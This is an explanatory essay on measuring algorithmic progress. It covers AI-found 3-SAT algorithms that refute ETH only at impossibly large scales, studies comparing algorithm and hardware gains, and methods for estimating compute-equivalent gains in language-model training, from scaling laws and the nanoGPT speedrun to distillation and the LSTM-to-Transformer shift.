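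Anthropic's algorithm has a lower crossover, but it is still far out of reach. In a news report, *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture*, Voss (2026) put it at more than 10^10,000 variables and attributed the number to Anthropic. But Majdoddin cites a remark in Anthropic's paper that the bound beats trying every assignment only when log m is above 8,000, where m is the number of clauses. For formulas with as many clauses as variables, he calculates a crossover of 2^8,046 clauses, or about 10^2,400.

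Majdoddin also tested whether careful engineering could bring the crossover down to a practical size. For counting solutions of formulas with one clause per variable, he lowered the crossover with the best known algorithms from 2^33,858 clauses to about 2^420, which is still far more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. He estimated that no algorithm built on the same grid-like plan can offer a gain on general 3-SAT with fewer than about 2^6,000 variables, whatever its constants. That limit does not apply to OpenAI's method, but its constants are the obstacle. Even with improvements that he could justify but not prove, Majdoddin puts its crossover near 2^370,000.

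The new algorithms therefore have no value in data centres today. With the year-long budget of 10²⁸ steps from the earlier examples, an owner using the algorithm with the best proved base can solve 3-SAT formulas of about 240 variables. At that size OpenAI's algorithm would try all 2²⁴⁰ combinations, which takes about 10⁴⁴ times as many steps, so the owner would keep the old program. Building more data centres would not help either, because no formula large enough to benefit from the new algorithms could be stored.

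### Problems that gain nothing even in theory

3-SAT is NP-complete, so a program for it can also solve every other problem in the large class NP, after a translation. But the faster algorithm for 3-SAT does not speed up all of these problems, even for gigantic n, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026). The best algorithms for Subset Sum, which asks whether some of n given numbers add up to a target, still take roughly 2^(n/2) steps, and the travelling salesman problem still takes roughly 2^n. Translating either problem into 3-SAT produces a formula with far more than n variables, and the extra variables cancel the speedup.

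The arithmetic is easy to see when the translation needs about n log n variables. Putting n log n in place of n in the new bound gives an exponent of roughly

n × √log n × log log n

which is larger than n, so the translated problem would take longer than 2^n. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) finds this obstacle in a group of network problems whose solutions must be connected. A natural way to express connectedness in a formula is to record each point's parent in a tree, and writing down which of n points is the parent takes about log n variables each time. Other problems, such as finding a large set of points with no links between them, translate more compactly and do get a subexponential algorithm.

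Much of what researchers deduced from ETH may also survive in a slightly weaker form. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) prove that the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Stearns and Hunt proposed in 1990, is equivalent to the statement that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps for any fixed ε > 0. The new algorithms do not contradict this hypothesis, because √log n grows more slowly than any power of n. The usual way of proving lower bounds still works under the weaker hypothesis, but it yields weaker bounds.

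### Worst cases and ordinary instances

Formulas with the same number of variables can differ greatly in difficulty, which a worst-case bound does not reflect. Random 3-SAT formulas with few clauses usually have many solutions, and a program soon finds one. When there are many clauses, contradictions appear early and rule out most of the search. The hardest formulas tend to lie in between, at around 4.26 clauses per variable, where about half of random formulas have a solution.

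An algorithm with a better worst-case bound may also fail to use the structure that formulas from industry often have. Dias and Lima give an example in which each clause links only two neighbouring variables in a chain, as in "x₁ or not x₂" and "x₂ or not x₃". Each variable that is true forces the one before it to be true, so a chain of n variables has exactly n + 1 solutions. In a model of the running time, they prove that one form of OpenAI's main-text algorithm needs at least about 2^((n/4)^(1/3)) steps to count them. For four million variables that is 2^100 steps, which would take the data centre in the earlier examples more than a century.

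A solver may become a hundred times faster on industrial formulas without any improvement in its worst-case bound. Researchers may also prove a better bound without changing any program in use.

### Recht's criticism, and the case for theory

In *Galactus the Devourer*, Ben Recht (2026), who writes the blog arg min, sees the new algorithm as a symptom of a wider failing. He goes back to 1965, when the mathematician Jack Edmonds found a way of pairing up points in a network and needed to explain why it was better than trying every pairing. Edmonds proposed calling an algorithm good if its running time never exceeds a reasonable function of the problem size. He also warned that a rigid criterion could hold back useful methods that did not meet it. Later theorists settled on polynomial time as good and exponential time as bad, although a running time of n^1000 is polynomial and useless. In Recht's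 view, researchers then wrote thousands of papers pursuing this definition, leaving "a zoo of confusing complexity results unmoored from the realities of computation".

According to Recht, OpenAI's algorithm is an exhaustive search for formulas with fewer than 10^(10^25) variables, a figure he got from ChatGPT. That is close to 2^(2^85), the size at which Dias and Lima say one of the preprint's inequalities begins to hold. Szeider's figure for the appendix method is far smaller, but the difference doesn't matter for Recht's purpose because nobody could write down a formula of either size.

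Defenders of theory can answer that ETH was a claim about how running time grows as inputs get arbitrarily large, so an algorithm that is faster only in the limit is enough to refute it. The result shows that an assumption behind hundreds of proofs is false, whether or not the algorithm is fast in practice. This is a good defence of the proofs' importance for theory, but it doesn't answer Recht's complaint about their practical value.

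The more general defence is that ignoring constants usually works. *galactic algorithms* concedes that theorists produce methods nobody can run, but counts asymptotic analysis among the field's great achievements because it can predict a program's speed without running it, often very accurately. Researchers can check how often this holds by going through many algorithms to see whether those with better bounds have worse constants.

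### A survey of algorithm families

In *Measuring the Pace of Innovation*, a survey of progress in algorithms, Sherry and Thompson checked whether including constants changes the measured improvement. They drew on 57 textbooks and more than a thousand research papers, and grouped algorithms into families that solve the same problem, such as sorting. For 62% of the families, they reconstructed the number of steps taken by the first and last algorithms, constants included. At n = 1 million, the improvement was nearly the same with the constants as without them. In the 7% of families that went from exponential to polynomial time, the constants fell by 29% on average.

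This is strong evidence that galactic algorithms are exceptions, at least among algorithms that textbooks discuss. Sherry and Thompson caution that the families they could not measure may be different, because complicated methods are harder to count and more likely to have large constants. They give matrix multiplication as an example. A method from 1990 and its successors have better bounds than the methods in use, but their constants are so large that Sherry and Thompson know of no implementation.

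The survey's main purpose was to compare algorithms with hardware. For each family, Sherry and Thompson calculated the average yearly improvement at a fixed problem size, using the bounds without constants. They set this against a standard benchmark of processor speed, which had risen about 50,000-fold since 1978. An early draft, with 128 families, gives these results:

| Problem size | Families that improved faster than hardware | Median improvement per year |
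|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 17% | 6% |
| 1 million | 30% | 15% |
| 1 billion | 45% | 28% |

The median family overtakes hardware only at a problem size of 1.23 trillion. In *How quickly do algorithms improve?*, Gordon (2021) reports that 43% of the 113 families in the published version matched or beat Moore's law on large problems. Moore's law is the observation that computing power doubles about every two years. In 14% of families, algorithms improved vastly more than hardware, mostly because a polynomial method had replaced an exponential one. Nearly half the families in the draft had hardly improved.

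Problem size has a large effect even within a family. For cycle detection, the total improvement is 16-fold at n = 100 and about 4 million-fold at n = 100 million. The finding that algorithms beat hardware in 43% of cases therefore applies to very large inputs. A company whose lists have a thousand entries would be closer to the 17% row.

The choice of families also affects the result. Textbooks may favour families with a history of progress, because there is more to teach about them. The first algorithm in a family is often brute force, and measuring from there makes later progress look larger than measuring from the first practical method would. Other choices make progress look smaller. The survey excludes approximate methods, and it counts an improvement only when the worst-case bound falls, so it would not count a satisfiability solver becoming a thousand times faster on industrial formulas.

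The same rule can give a score that is far too high. With a hidden constant of 1 and base-2 logarithms, the new k-SAT bound at n = 1 million is about 2^33,000 times lower than 2^n. Dropping the constant would count that whole factor as a gain, even though OpenAI's algorithm is an exhaustive search at that size.

### Running old and new programs on old and new machines

Practical progress has to be measured by running programs. A program from 2020 on a computer from 2020 is much faster than a program from 2000 on a computer from 2000, but that comparison mixes two causes. The way to separate them is to run both programs on both machines. Suppose the times for one job are as follows:

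| | Old machine | New machine |
|---|---|---|
| Old program | 1,000 seconds | 50 seconds |
| New program | 100 seconds | 2 seconds |

The new program on the new machine is 500 times as fast as the old program on the old machine. The new machine speeds up the old program by a factor of 20 and the new program by a factor of 50. Likewise, the new program is 10 times as fast as the old one on the old machine and 25 times as fast on the new one. If the software and hardware gains were independent, the total speed-up would be 200, and the new program would take 5 seconds on the new machine instead of 2. The additional factor of 2.5 comes from the combination, and may be because the new program needs more memory than the old machine has, or uses several processor cores at once.

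If a study fills only three of the cells, how it counts this joint gain depends on the calculation. Multiplying 20 by 10 gives 200, which omits the joint gain, while dividing the total of 500 by the hardware's 20 credits all of it to the program. Someone choosing between new software and more of today's machines needs the right-hand column, where the program's compute-equivalent gain is 25.

The best-known claim of this kind is much less careful. In 2010 the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology repeated a calculation by the mathematician Martin Grötschel, which Sherry and Thompson quote. Grötschel calculated that a production-planning model would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988, using the computers and linear programming methods of the day. (Linear programming finds the best plan when costs and limits are all simple sums.) By 2003 it took about a minute, a 43-million-fold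 improvement. He attributed a factor of about 1,000 to faster processors and about 43,000 to better algorithms.

The 82-year time for 1988 must be an extrapolation, since nobody could have run the program that long. The two factors also multiply exactly to the total, which leaves no room for a joint gain. The larger problem is that the figures come from a single model. The old method did very badly on it, and a new method has the most to gain on such models. The council used this case to support a claim that algorithms in general had vastly outpaced processors. Sherry and Thompson object that one case study cannot support that claim, and their survey found that progress differs by orders of magnitude between algorithm families.

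Averages over many problems give much smaller numbers. In 2022 Thorsten Koch and colleagues compared solvers from about 2001 with those of 2020 on linear programs and on mixed-integer programs, in which some quantities, such as the number of lorries, must be whole numbers. They attributed a factor of about 20 to hardware. Algorithms contributed a factor of about 9 for linear programs and about 50 for mixed-integer ones, which gives total speed-ups of about 180 and 1,000.

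| Study | Period | Gain from algorithms | Gain from hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production-planning model | 1988–2003 | 43,000 | 1,000 |
| Koch and colleagues, linear programs | 2001–2020 | 9 | 20 |
| Koch and colleagues, mixed-integer programs | 2001–2020 | 50 | 20 |

The algorithmic gain on the production-planning model was equivalent to a doubling every year, whereas a factor of 9 over 19 years is about 12% a year. Part of the difference may be because methods for linear programming improved faster before 2001 than after. But the two studies differ in both period and choice of problems, so comparing them cannot establish how much each contributes to the difference.

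Koch and colleagues warn that their averages considerably understate the progress of algorithms, again because of the choice of problems. A speed-up is a ratio of two times, so it can be calculated only where the old solver finishes. If a new solver takes ten seconds on a problem that the old one cannot solve in a day, the gain is more than 8,640, but the exact ratio is unknown and cannot be included in the average. New solvers now take seconds on many problems that the old ones could not solve in any reasonable time. Public test collections can also overstate progress, because solvers tuned on a collection tend to do better on it than on a customer's new problem.

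In 2020, Johannes Fichte, Markus Hecher and Stefan Szeider made this comparison for satisfiability in a contest they called a time leap challenge. They compared modern solvers running on a computer about twenty years old with solvers about twenty years old running on a modern computer. These are the two mixed cells of the table, and comparing them shows directly which kind of progress contributed more. In the invented example, the old program on the new machine would win, taking 50 seconds against 100. In the real contest, they concluded that progress in algorithms had at least as much impact as progress in hardware.

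The contest scored solvers by how many formulas they solved within a time limit, which avoids the problem of missing ratios because an unsolved formula counts as a failure. But the count cannot be converted into a number of machines without knowing how much more time the loser would have needed. It also depends on which formulas are in the set. Easy formulas add a point to both sides. Formulas that only modern techniques can solve add points to the side with the new solvers, and a faster processor could not make up the difference, because when running time grows exponentially, extra speed only slightly increases the size of formula a solver can handle. A set of formulas that the old solvers could nearly finish would favour the new machine.

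## Measuring how much training compute an AI method replaces

Researchers train models with different amounts of compute, fit a scaling law to the results, and calculate a new training method's compute-equivalent gain from the fitted curves. They rely on experiments because nobody knows the smallest number of operations that could train a language model to a given standard, so they have no formula, such as c^n, to compare between the old method and the new one.

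The error in these curves is usually the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position the model gives a probability p to the token that comes next, and the loss is the average of −ln p. A loss of 3.28 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 1 in 27. No model can reach a loss of zero, because nobody can fully predict what comes next in a text.

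### The gain as a distance between two curves

A common form of the scaling law is

L = E + A × C^(−α)

Here L is the loss, C is training compute, E is the loss that no amount of compute removes, and A and α are constants fitted to the results. The part above E is the reducible loss, and α is the scaling exponent. Solving for C gives the compute that the old method needs to reach a loss L:

C = (A ÷ (L − E))^(1/α)

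Suppose that with equal compute the old method reaches a loss of L_old and the new one reaches L_new. The formula gives the old method's compute at each of these losses. Dividing one by the other cancels A and leaves

G = ((L_old − E) ÷ (L_new − E))^(1/α)

On a graph of loss against the logarithm of compute, log G is the horizontal distance between the two curves. This distance is the same at every loss if the curves share the same E and exponent α, but the gain changes with scale if their exponents differ.

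A method that cuts the reducible loss by 10% has a gain of 0.9^(−1/α), which depends heavily on the exponent:

| Scaling exponent α | Cut in reducible loss from doubling compute | Gain from a 10% cut | Gain from a 20% cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3.4% | 8.2 | 87 |
| 0.10 | 6.7% | 2.9 | 9.3 |
| 0.15 | 9.9% | 2.0 | 4.4 |

When the exponent α is 0.05, the old method needs just over three doublings of compute to match a 10% cut in loss. When α is 0.15, it needs about one. Small errors in α also matter when α is small. At 0.05, matching a 10% cut takes 8.2 times as much compute, but if the true value is 0.045 it takes 10.4 times as much, and if it is 0.055 it takes 6.8 times as much.

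E is hard to measure because the loss gets close to it only with far more compute than any experiment uses. Suppose the old method reaches a loss of 3.259 with 10¹⁹ FLOP and 3.000 with 10²⁰. Many pairs of E and α fit both points exactly. For three of these pairs, the table below shows how much compute the old method would need to reach a lower loss, as a multiple of 10²⁰ FLOP.

| Assumed E | α that fits | To reach 2.90 | To reach 2.50 |
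|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | 0.079 | 2.8 | 470 |
| 2.0 | 0.100 | 2.9 | 1,024 |
| 2.3 | 0.137 | 3.1 | 9,600 |

An error in E has little effect close to the data, because the fitted α shifts to compensate. At a loss of 2.50, far from the data, the highest estimate of the compute multiple is twenty times the lowest. If α is taken from one study and E from another, α no longer compensates, so an error in E matters even close to the data. For example, with α fixed at 0.10, the multiple for a loss of 2.90 is 2.2 if E is 1.7 and 4.7 if E is 2.3.

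### Running the experiment

The safest way to measure a gain is to train both methods over the same range of losses and avoid extrapolating. The experimenter first chooses a target, such as a loss on a fixed body of text or a benchmark score. Loss falls smoothly as compute rises, so it is easy to interpolate. Benchmark scores are closer to what users care about, but they can jump or level off.

The measured gain also depends on tuning. Every training method has settings, such as how much each step adjusts the model and how to divide compute between a larger model and more text. If the experimenter spends a month tuning the new method but takes the old one's settings from a paper, part of the measured gain comes from tuning. Byrnes (2026) recounts in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that even leading developers spent years using a mistaken rule for dividing compute between model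 size and text, which they corrected only in 2022. Byrnes suggests that they missed the mistake because it did little harm in smaller runs, and because finding it took a series of very expensive ones.

The experimenter then trains each method at several sizes. The losses might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Training compute | Old method's loss | New method's loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × 10¹⁸ FLOP | 3.42 | 3.29 |
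| 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP | 3.32 | 3.20 |
| 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP | 3.23 | 3.12 |
| 8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP | 3.15 | – |

The new method reaches 3.20 with 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. For the old method, 3.20 lies three-eighths of the way from 3.23 to 3.15, so interpolating on a logarithmic compute scale gives 4 × 2^(3/8) × 10¹⁸ FLOP, or about 5.2 × 10¹⁸. The gain is therefore about 2.6, the ratio of the old method's compute to the new method's. The old method never reached 3.12, so estimating the gain there would mean extrapolating.

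Training the same model twice gives slightly different losses, and here a difference of 0.01 changes the gain by about 9%. Tuning the two methods unequally can cause a larger error. If proper tuning would have lowered all the old method's losses by 0.03, the true gain at a loss of 3.20 is 2.0.

A new method often consists of several changes, and researchers estimate what each contributes by removing them one at a time, a process called ablation. The separate gains may not multiply to the total. Gundlach and colleagues ran ablations on the Transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models. Byrnes notes that in their experiments, reverting single components of the modern version hurt performance more than reverting all of them together, because the old components also worked well together.

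### The nanoGPT speedrun

The nanoGPT speedrun is a public contest that fixes both the result and the hardware. Entrants train a small language model to about the loss of GPT-2 on one machine with eight Nvidia H100 chips, and the fastest time wins. The contest began in May 2024 with a time of 45 minutes, which nearly a hundred records reduced to 39.9 seconds. *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) cut the time to 6.7 seconds in October 2026.

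That is about 400 times faster than the original program. If training could be split perfectly among machines, someone using the original program would need about 400 of them to finish in 6.7 seconds. But this is not the compute-equivalent gain, because the time depends on more than the amount of compute:

time = tokens × operations per token ÷ operations per second

An entrant can reduce the number of operations by training on less text or using a smaller network. Getting more operations per second out of the same chips also saves time, but it doesn't change the amount of compute used.

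Figures from late 2025 make it possible to partly separate compute savings from better chip use. The record was then 2 minutes 20 seconds, about 19 times faster than at the start. According to *modded-nanogpt*, the contest's code repository, the model needed 0.73 billion tokens instead of 10 billion, or 13.7 times fewer. The remaining factor of 1.4 came from processing tokens faster. Better chip use explains some of that, but entrants had also changed the network, which changed the number of operations per token. If that number had stayed the same, the compute-equivalent gain would have been 13.7, and the factor of 1.4 would have come from better chip use.

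*How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, a 2025 analysis, divides the savings differently, attributing roughly 19 seconds to machine-learning changes and 9 to engineering. These groups do not correspond exactly to fewer operations and faster chips. For example, the machine-learning group includes wider use of a 16-bit number format, which speeds up each operation but does not remove any.

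Brunborg lists every record since January 2025, and some involved no new training method. For example, upgrading PyTorch, the software library that runs the calculations, saved 4.2 seconds. When improvements are small, how runs are timed can matter as much as the training method. A new timing procedure raised the 21st record from 176 to 179.8 seconds, a difference larger than the improvement in most later records.

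Another track of the contest counts training steps instead of seconds, so chip speed doesn't affect the score. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that AI agents lowered the number of steps from a human baseline of 2,990 to 2,930 over two weeks. If each step takes the same number of operations, the gain is 1.02. That figure excludes the roughly 14,000 H200 chip-hours the agents used for some 10,000 trial runs. At a saving of 2%, a developer would have to apply the improvement to about 700,000 chip-hours of training to save as much compute as the search used, assuming it works as well elsewhere. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* shows that Claude Fable 5 later reached 2,726 steps, although the human record was still lower.

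Brunborg's record of 6.7 seconds is especially hard to convert into compute. The entry uses the machine's CPUs, which earlier entrants had left mostly idle, to build a table from 37 billion tokens of text. The table lists which tokens follow each short sequence. The model receives the most common ones as extra input and learns how much weight to give them. The entry therefore uses almost four times as much text as the original run, but mostly looks it up instead of training on it.

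This also weakens the assumption that both methods reach the same result. Some passages in the test text, such as a speech from *The Merchant of Venice*, appear only one to five times in the table's sources. On these, a model without hints has a loss of 3.4 to 4.6, compared with 0.03 to 0.19 for the record model. Brunborg says most of the improvement comes from more ordinary phrases. Still, a model that lowers its average loss by looking text up needs the table whenever it runs, and it may be worse at reasoning than another model with the same loss.

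Nous Research's *Efficient pretraining with token superposition* proposes counting a method as an efficiency gain in pretraining, the main training run on general text, only if it leaves the finished model's architecture unchanged. The paper's own method meets this rule by merging groups of neighbouring tokens during part of training, so that the same compute covers more text. The rule excludes architecture changes that save training compute but make the model slower or less capable in use. But it would also exclude the Transformer, which replaced an earlier architecture.

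### What counts as an algorithmic gain

In the speedrun, the hardware is fixed and the code is public. When people compare commercial models from different years, they also have to decide which improvements to call algorithmic. Byrnes sorts progress in language models since 2018 into five groups:

| Group | Examples | Byrnes's rough estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Core learning algorithm | Network design, rules for adjusting the model | Under 10 times, beyond the Transformer and the correction of 2022 |
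| Handling long inputs | Designs that need less memory per token | Important, but no figure |
| Optimisations for a particular set-up | Number formats, splitting work among chips | Perhaps 20 times over a hasty first version and 3 times later on, with a ceiling |
| Data | Expert-written text, filtering, distillation | Important, but no figure |
| Changes that are not really about efficiency | Training on human feedback, long reasoning, images, tools | None |

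The most detailed estimate is for the core learning algorithm. Byrnes credits mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, with a factor of 2 or 3. He credits five smaller changes with a combined factor of less than 1.5, and everything else with about 2. A reader objected that the ablations behind these figures covered six changes, while the field has produced more than forty. The reader put Muon, a newer rule for adjusting the model, at about 2 on its own. One of the researchers who ran the ablations replied that their study stopped in mid-2023 and deliberately left out Muon and other later work. Byrnes first estimated a total of 3 to 5, but raised it to 10 after such comments.

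The size of an algorithmic gain depends greatly on which improvements are counted. In 2019, OpenAI spent about $43,000 to train GPT-2. By early 2026, a program called nanochat could match it on a set of knowledge and reasoning tests for $73, about 600 times less. Byrnes suggests that this reduction could be the product of four factors: 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from the core algorithm, 2.5 from optimisations and 8 from better data. The algorithmic gain would then be 5 if only the core algorithm counts, 40 if data also counts, and 100 if optimisations count as well. The four factors are guesses meant to show that the total is plausible, so they are not evidence of how much data contributed.

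**Data quality.** Better training text helps more on some targets than on others. GPT-2 was trained on web pages linked on Reddit, and nanochat on a carefully filtered collection of educational material. The filtered material probably helps a great deal on tests of knowledge and reasoning, but much less with predicting a fixed sample of ordinary text. A researcher who measures loss on such a sample will therefore find a smaller gain from data than one who uses a benchmark.

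Comparing finished models cannot show whether data or training methods caused a difference in performance. A reader of Byrnes's essay pointed out that Gopher, a DeepMind model from 2021, matched two model families from 2023 on a test called HellaSwag with about a tenth of their compute. The reader took this as evidence of a tenfold gain from better methods. Byrnes replied that Gopher's training data included about twenty times as much text from books, which could also explain the result. Researchers would have to train each design on each dataset to separate the two effects, just as they run old and new solvers on old and new machines.

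Models also learn from synthetic data, which is text that other AI systems have produced. Byrnes counts this as data, but a reader argued that it belongs with algorithms, because better algorithms make the data better. The reader cited AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind system that learned the game of Go by playing against itself. The argument is convincing for AlphaGo Zero, which had no human games to learn from, but less convincing for a company that pays experts to write training examples, since a competitor with the same algorithm and no examples would not get the same model.

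Epoch AI attributes most of the recent progress in training efficiency to better data, so it prefers the term "software progress". It is not sure that data accounts for all of the measured gain, because some studies that tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data still found very fast progress.

**Post-training.** After pretraining, developers train a model further on examples of good answers, on people's ratings, or on problems whose answers a program can check. Byrnes doesn't count most of this as an efficiency gain. A reader objected that a much smaller model with such training can match a larger one without it, which is what a compute-equivalent gain measures. Davidson and colleagues did calculate this gain for InstructGPT, but it varies enormously from one test to another. Some of the new abilities may be impossible to match with any amount of extra pretraining, in which case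 there is no figure to report. The new method's total should also include the compute used in post-training, but Epoch AI finds that developers publish too little about it to establish a trend.

Utilisation is the percentage of their rated maximum operations per second that chips achieve during training. It falls below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for each other. A reader of Byrnes's essay collected figures for large training systems and found 30% in 2019, 46% in 2022, between 38% and 55% in 2024, and 39% in 2025. The reader concluded that optimisations had contributed a factor of about 2. Byrnes's factor of 20 measures how much engineers can improve a hasty first version on one fixed set-up. Both can be right, because larger clusters lose more time to communication, and engineers have to keep improving the software just to hold utilisation steady.

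This makes double counting easy. Suppose a company doubles its number of chips and its utilisation falls from 60% to 40%, and engineers then bring it back to 60%. Someone who counts a factor of 2 for the chips and 1.5 for the engineers' work gets 3, but the company performs only twice as many operations per second as before. Byrnes suspects that similar double counting inflates some of the yearly rates that AI companies quote.

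Counting the operations actually performed avoids the problem, because that count already reflects utilisation. Another reader noted that hardware gains are still hard to separate from software gains, since a new chip is often faster only after programmers rewrite their code to use its new features.

### Why distillation does not extend the frontier

Distillation, in which a small "student" model learns from a larger "teacher", can produce some of the largest measured gains. DistilBERT, an early example, learned from the language model BERT and kept 97% of BERT's performance. According to Epoch AI, training DistilBERT took only 3% as much compute as training BERT, an apparent 33-fold gain. This figure is too high, because ordinary training would need somewhat less than BERT's full compute to reach 97% of BERT's performance.

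The figure also leaves out the compute used to train the teacher. If a developer trains BERT only to distil it once, the total is 103% of BERT's compute, so distillation saves nothing. If the developer makes ten different students from the same teacher, the total is 130%, compared with 1,000% for training ten models from scratch, which is a gain of 7.7 times. With a hundred students, the gain is 25 times. It approaches 33 times only when the teacher's compute is spread over very many students, or when someone else has already trained the teacher.

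Even with a free teacher, a developer cannot surpass the teacher's performance, because the student model only learns to imitate the teacher's answers. The student's performance rises quickly with compute at first, then levels off near the teacher's. Up to that level, the student's curve lies far to the left of the curve for ordinary training. Above that level, the horizontal distance between the curves cannot be measured, because the student's performance does not go any higher.

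Suppose a company's best model took 10²⁶ FLOP to train. At DistilBERT's ratio, the company could make a slightly weaker copy with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. To get the same 33-fold gain when using 10²⁶ FLOP for distillation, it would need a teacher good enough to produce a model that matches 3.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP of ordinary training. The company has no such teacher, and getting one by ordinary training would take the full 3.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

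Byrnes and one reader disagreed about whether distillation can explain why models of a given quality get cheaper every year. The reader argued that it gives a one-time saving when developers first adopt it, after which small and large models improve together. Byrnes replied that a better teacher makes a better student of the same size. In a hypothetical example, distilling an older model into 100 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and a newer one into 40 billion might produce students with equal scores. The reader accepted this for students of a fixed size. The cost of a given result can therefore keep falling even if the distillation method doesn't improve, as long as someone keeps paying to train better teachers.

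A model can get around the teacher's limit by acting as its own teacher, much as AlphaGo Zero did. A model usually answers better when it can reason for longer, and developers can improve it by training it to give those better answers with less reasoning. The compute used for the long reasoning is then part of the compute needed to produce the new model.

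## Checking whether the gain holds at another scale

Researchers usually test a new training method in small runs because those are cheap, and developers then use it in runs that may be a million times larger. The gain measured in the small test holds at the larger scale only if, as compute grows, the old and new methods improve at the same rate.

### When the curves are not parallel

On a log-log graph of reducible loss against compute, each method's scaling law is a straight line whose downward slope is its exponent α. If two methods have the same exponent, their lines are parallel and the gain is constant. The gain is scale-dependent, growing with compute, if the new method's line is steeper.

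How fast the gain grows follows from the two scaling laws. Suppose the new method trains with compute C. The old method reaches the same loss with compute C_old when

A_old × C_old^(−α_old) = A_new × C^(−α_new)

Solving for C_old and dividing by C gives

G(C) = k × C^(α_new ÷ α_old − 1)

where k = (A_old ÷ A_new)^(1/α_old). When the exponents are equal, the power of C is zero and G is just k. Otherwise even a small difference matters over a wide range of compute. The table below takes an old method with an exponent of 0.10 and four invented new methods, each of which has a gain of 2 in a test at 10¹⁸ FLOP.

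| New method's exponent | Gain at 10¹⁸ FLOP | Gain at 10²² FLOP | Gain at 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 2 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.11 | 2 | 5 | 13 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 13 | 80 |

A developer who tested these methods only at 10¹⁸ FLOP could not tell them apart. Using the one with the exponent of 0.09 would triple the cost of a run at 10²⁶ FLOP.

C in this formula is the new method's budget. If C is the old method's budget, the power becomes 1 − α_old ÷ α_new, which is smaller. An exponential algorithm's gain is likewise smaller at the old problem size than at the new one. The formula also assumes that both methods have the same irreducible loss. If the old method's irreducible loss is higher, no amount of compute can take it below that level, so the gain at lower losses has no finite value.

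### From LSTMs to Transformers

The best evidence that real gains behave this way comes from Gundlach and colleagues. They set out to explain a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that better algorithms had cut the compute needed to pretrain a language model by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. The gains from individual inventions in those years seemed far too small to multiply to that figure.

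The ablations compared how much compute each altered version of a Transformer needed to reach a loss of 5.3. The model had 3.6 million parameters, which is tiny by commercial standards.

| Modern feature | What it replaced | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalising signals before each layer's main calculation | Normalising them afterwards | 1.87 |
| AdamW, a rule for adjusting the model | Stochastic gradient descent, an older rule | 1.67 |
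| Rotary encoding of each token's position | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU, a formula for how units respond to their input | GeLU | 1.17 |
| RMSNorm, a simpler kind of normalisation | Layer normalisation | 1.09 |
| Newer schedules for the size of each adjustment | Older schedules | Under 1.05 |

They also built a "Retro" Transformer, close to the original 2017 design, which reverses every change in the table except the one to the adjustment rule. Multiplying the separate gains gives a predicted efficiency gain of 3.55 times for the modern version over the Retro one, but the measured gain was 1.33 times.

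Before 2017 most language models were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks). An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries forward a summary of what it has read, whereas a Transformer can look back at every earlier token directly. The modern Transformer reached a loss of 5.3 with about 10¹⁵ FLOP, and the LSTM needed 6.3 times as much. For changes they could not test, Gundlach and colleagues used factors from other studies: 2 for mixture-of-experts models, 3 for better data and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Multiplying all four factors together still gives only about 60, and 22,000 is about 365 times that.

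Training the Transformer and the LSTM at eight sizes, with equal effort on tuning, revealed most of the missing factor. The largest Transformer had 29 million parameters and the largest LSTM had 11 million. At a loss of 4.4, which takes the Transformer about 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP to reach, its gain over the LSTM had risen from 6.3 to 26. The Retro Transformer's curve was nearly parallel to the modern Transformer's, so the smaller inventions since 2017 seem to help by about the same factor at every scale tested.

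In November 2026 Gundlach and colleagues revised the paper. The two measured gains are now 7.9 and 29, and the fitted exponents are 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. By the formula above, the gain grows as C^0.39, so each tenfold increase in compute multiplies it by about 2.4.

The second scale-dependent change is the 2022 correction to the rule for dividing compute between model size and training text. The older rule, from Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI, put most of any extra compute into a larger model. The newer one, called Chinchilla after a DeepMind model, increases model size and text equally. Gundlach and colleagues calculated this gain, rather than measuring it, by assuming that the Chinchilla scaling law is true and working out how much compute a developer wastes by following Kaplan's rule. The two rules are about equally efficient near 10²⁰ FLOP but diverge at larger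 scales, so the gain depends on scale even though no exponent has changed.

To estimate the total gain, Gundlach and colleagues extended the curves to the compute of notable models in each year, which they put at about 10²³ FLOP for 2025. At that scale, all the changes together give a 21,400-fold gain in compute efficiency over an LSTM. Switching to a Transformer scaled by Kaplan's rule contributes a factor of 846, the Chinchilla correction nearly 10, and everything else about 2.5. Because these factors multiply, the researchers compare their logarithms, and by that measure the first two changes, which depend on scale, make up 91% of the total. The revision considerably changed their separate breakdown for 2023.

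| Change, at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP | Original version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer with Kaplan's rule | 725 | 352 |
| Chinchilla correction | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| Everything else | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Total | 6,930 | 3,360 |

The share of the two scale-dependent changes barely moved, from 89% to 88%, although the total halved.

If this is right, the amount of data-centre capacity the Transformer is equivalent to depends on how much compute its user already has. Switching from LSTMs to Transformers reduces the compute needed by a factor of about ten for a student with a single chip, and by a factor of thousands for a large company. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* calculates from the original figures that if training runs had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, the 21,400-fold gain would have been only 155-fold. Nearly all of this smaller gain would still have come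 from replacing LSTMs.

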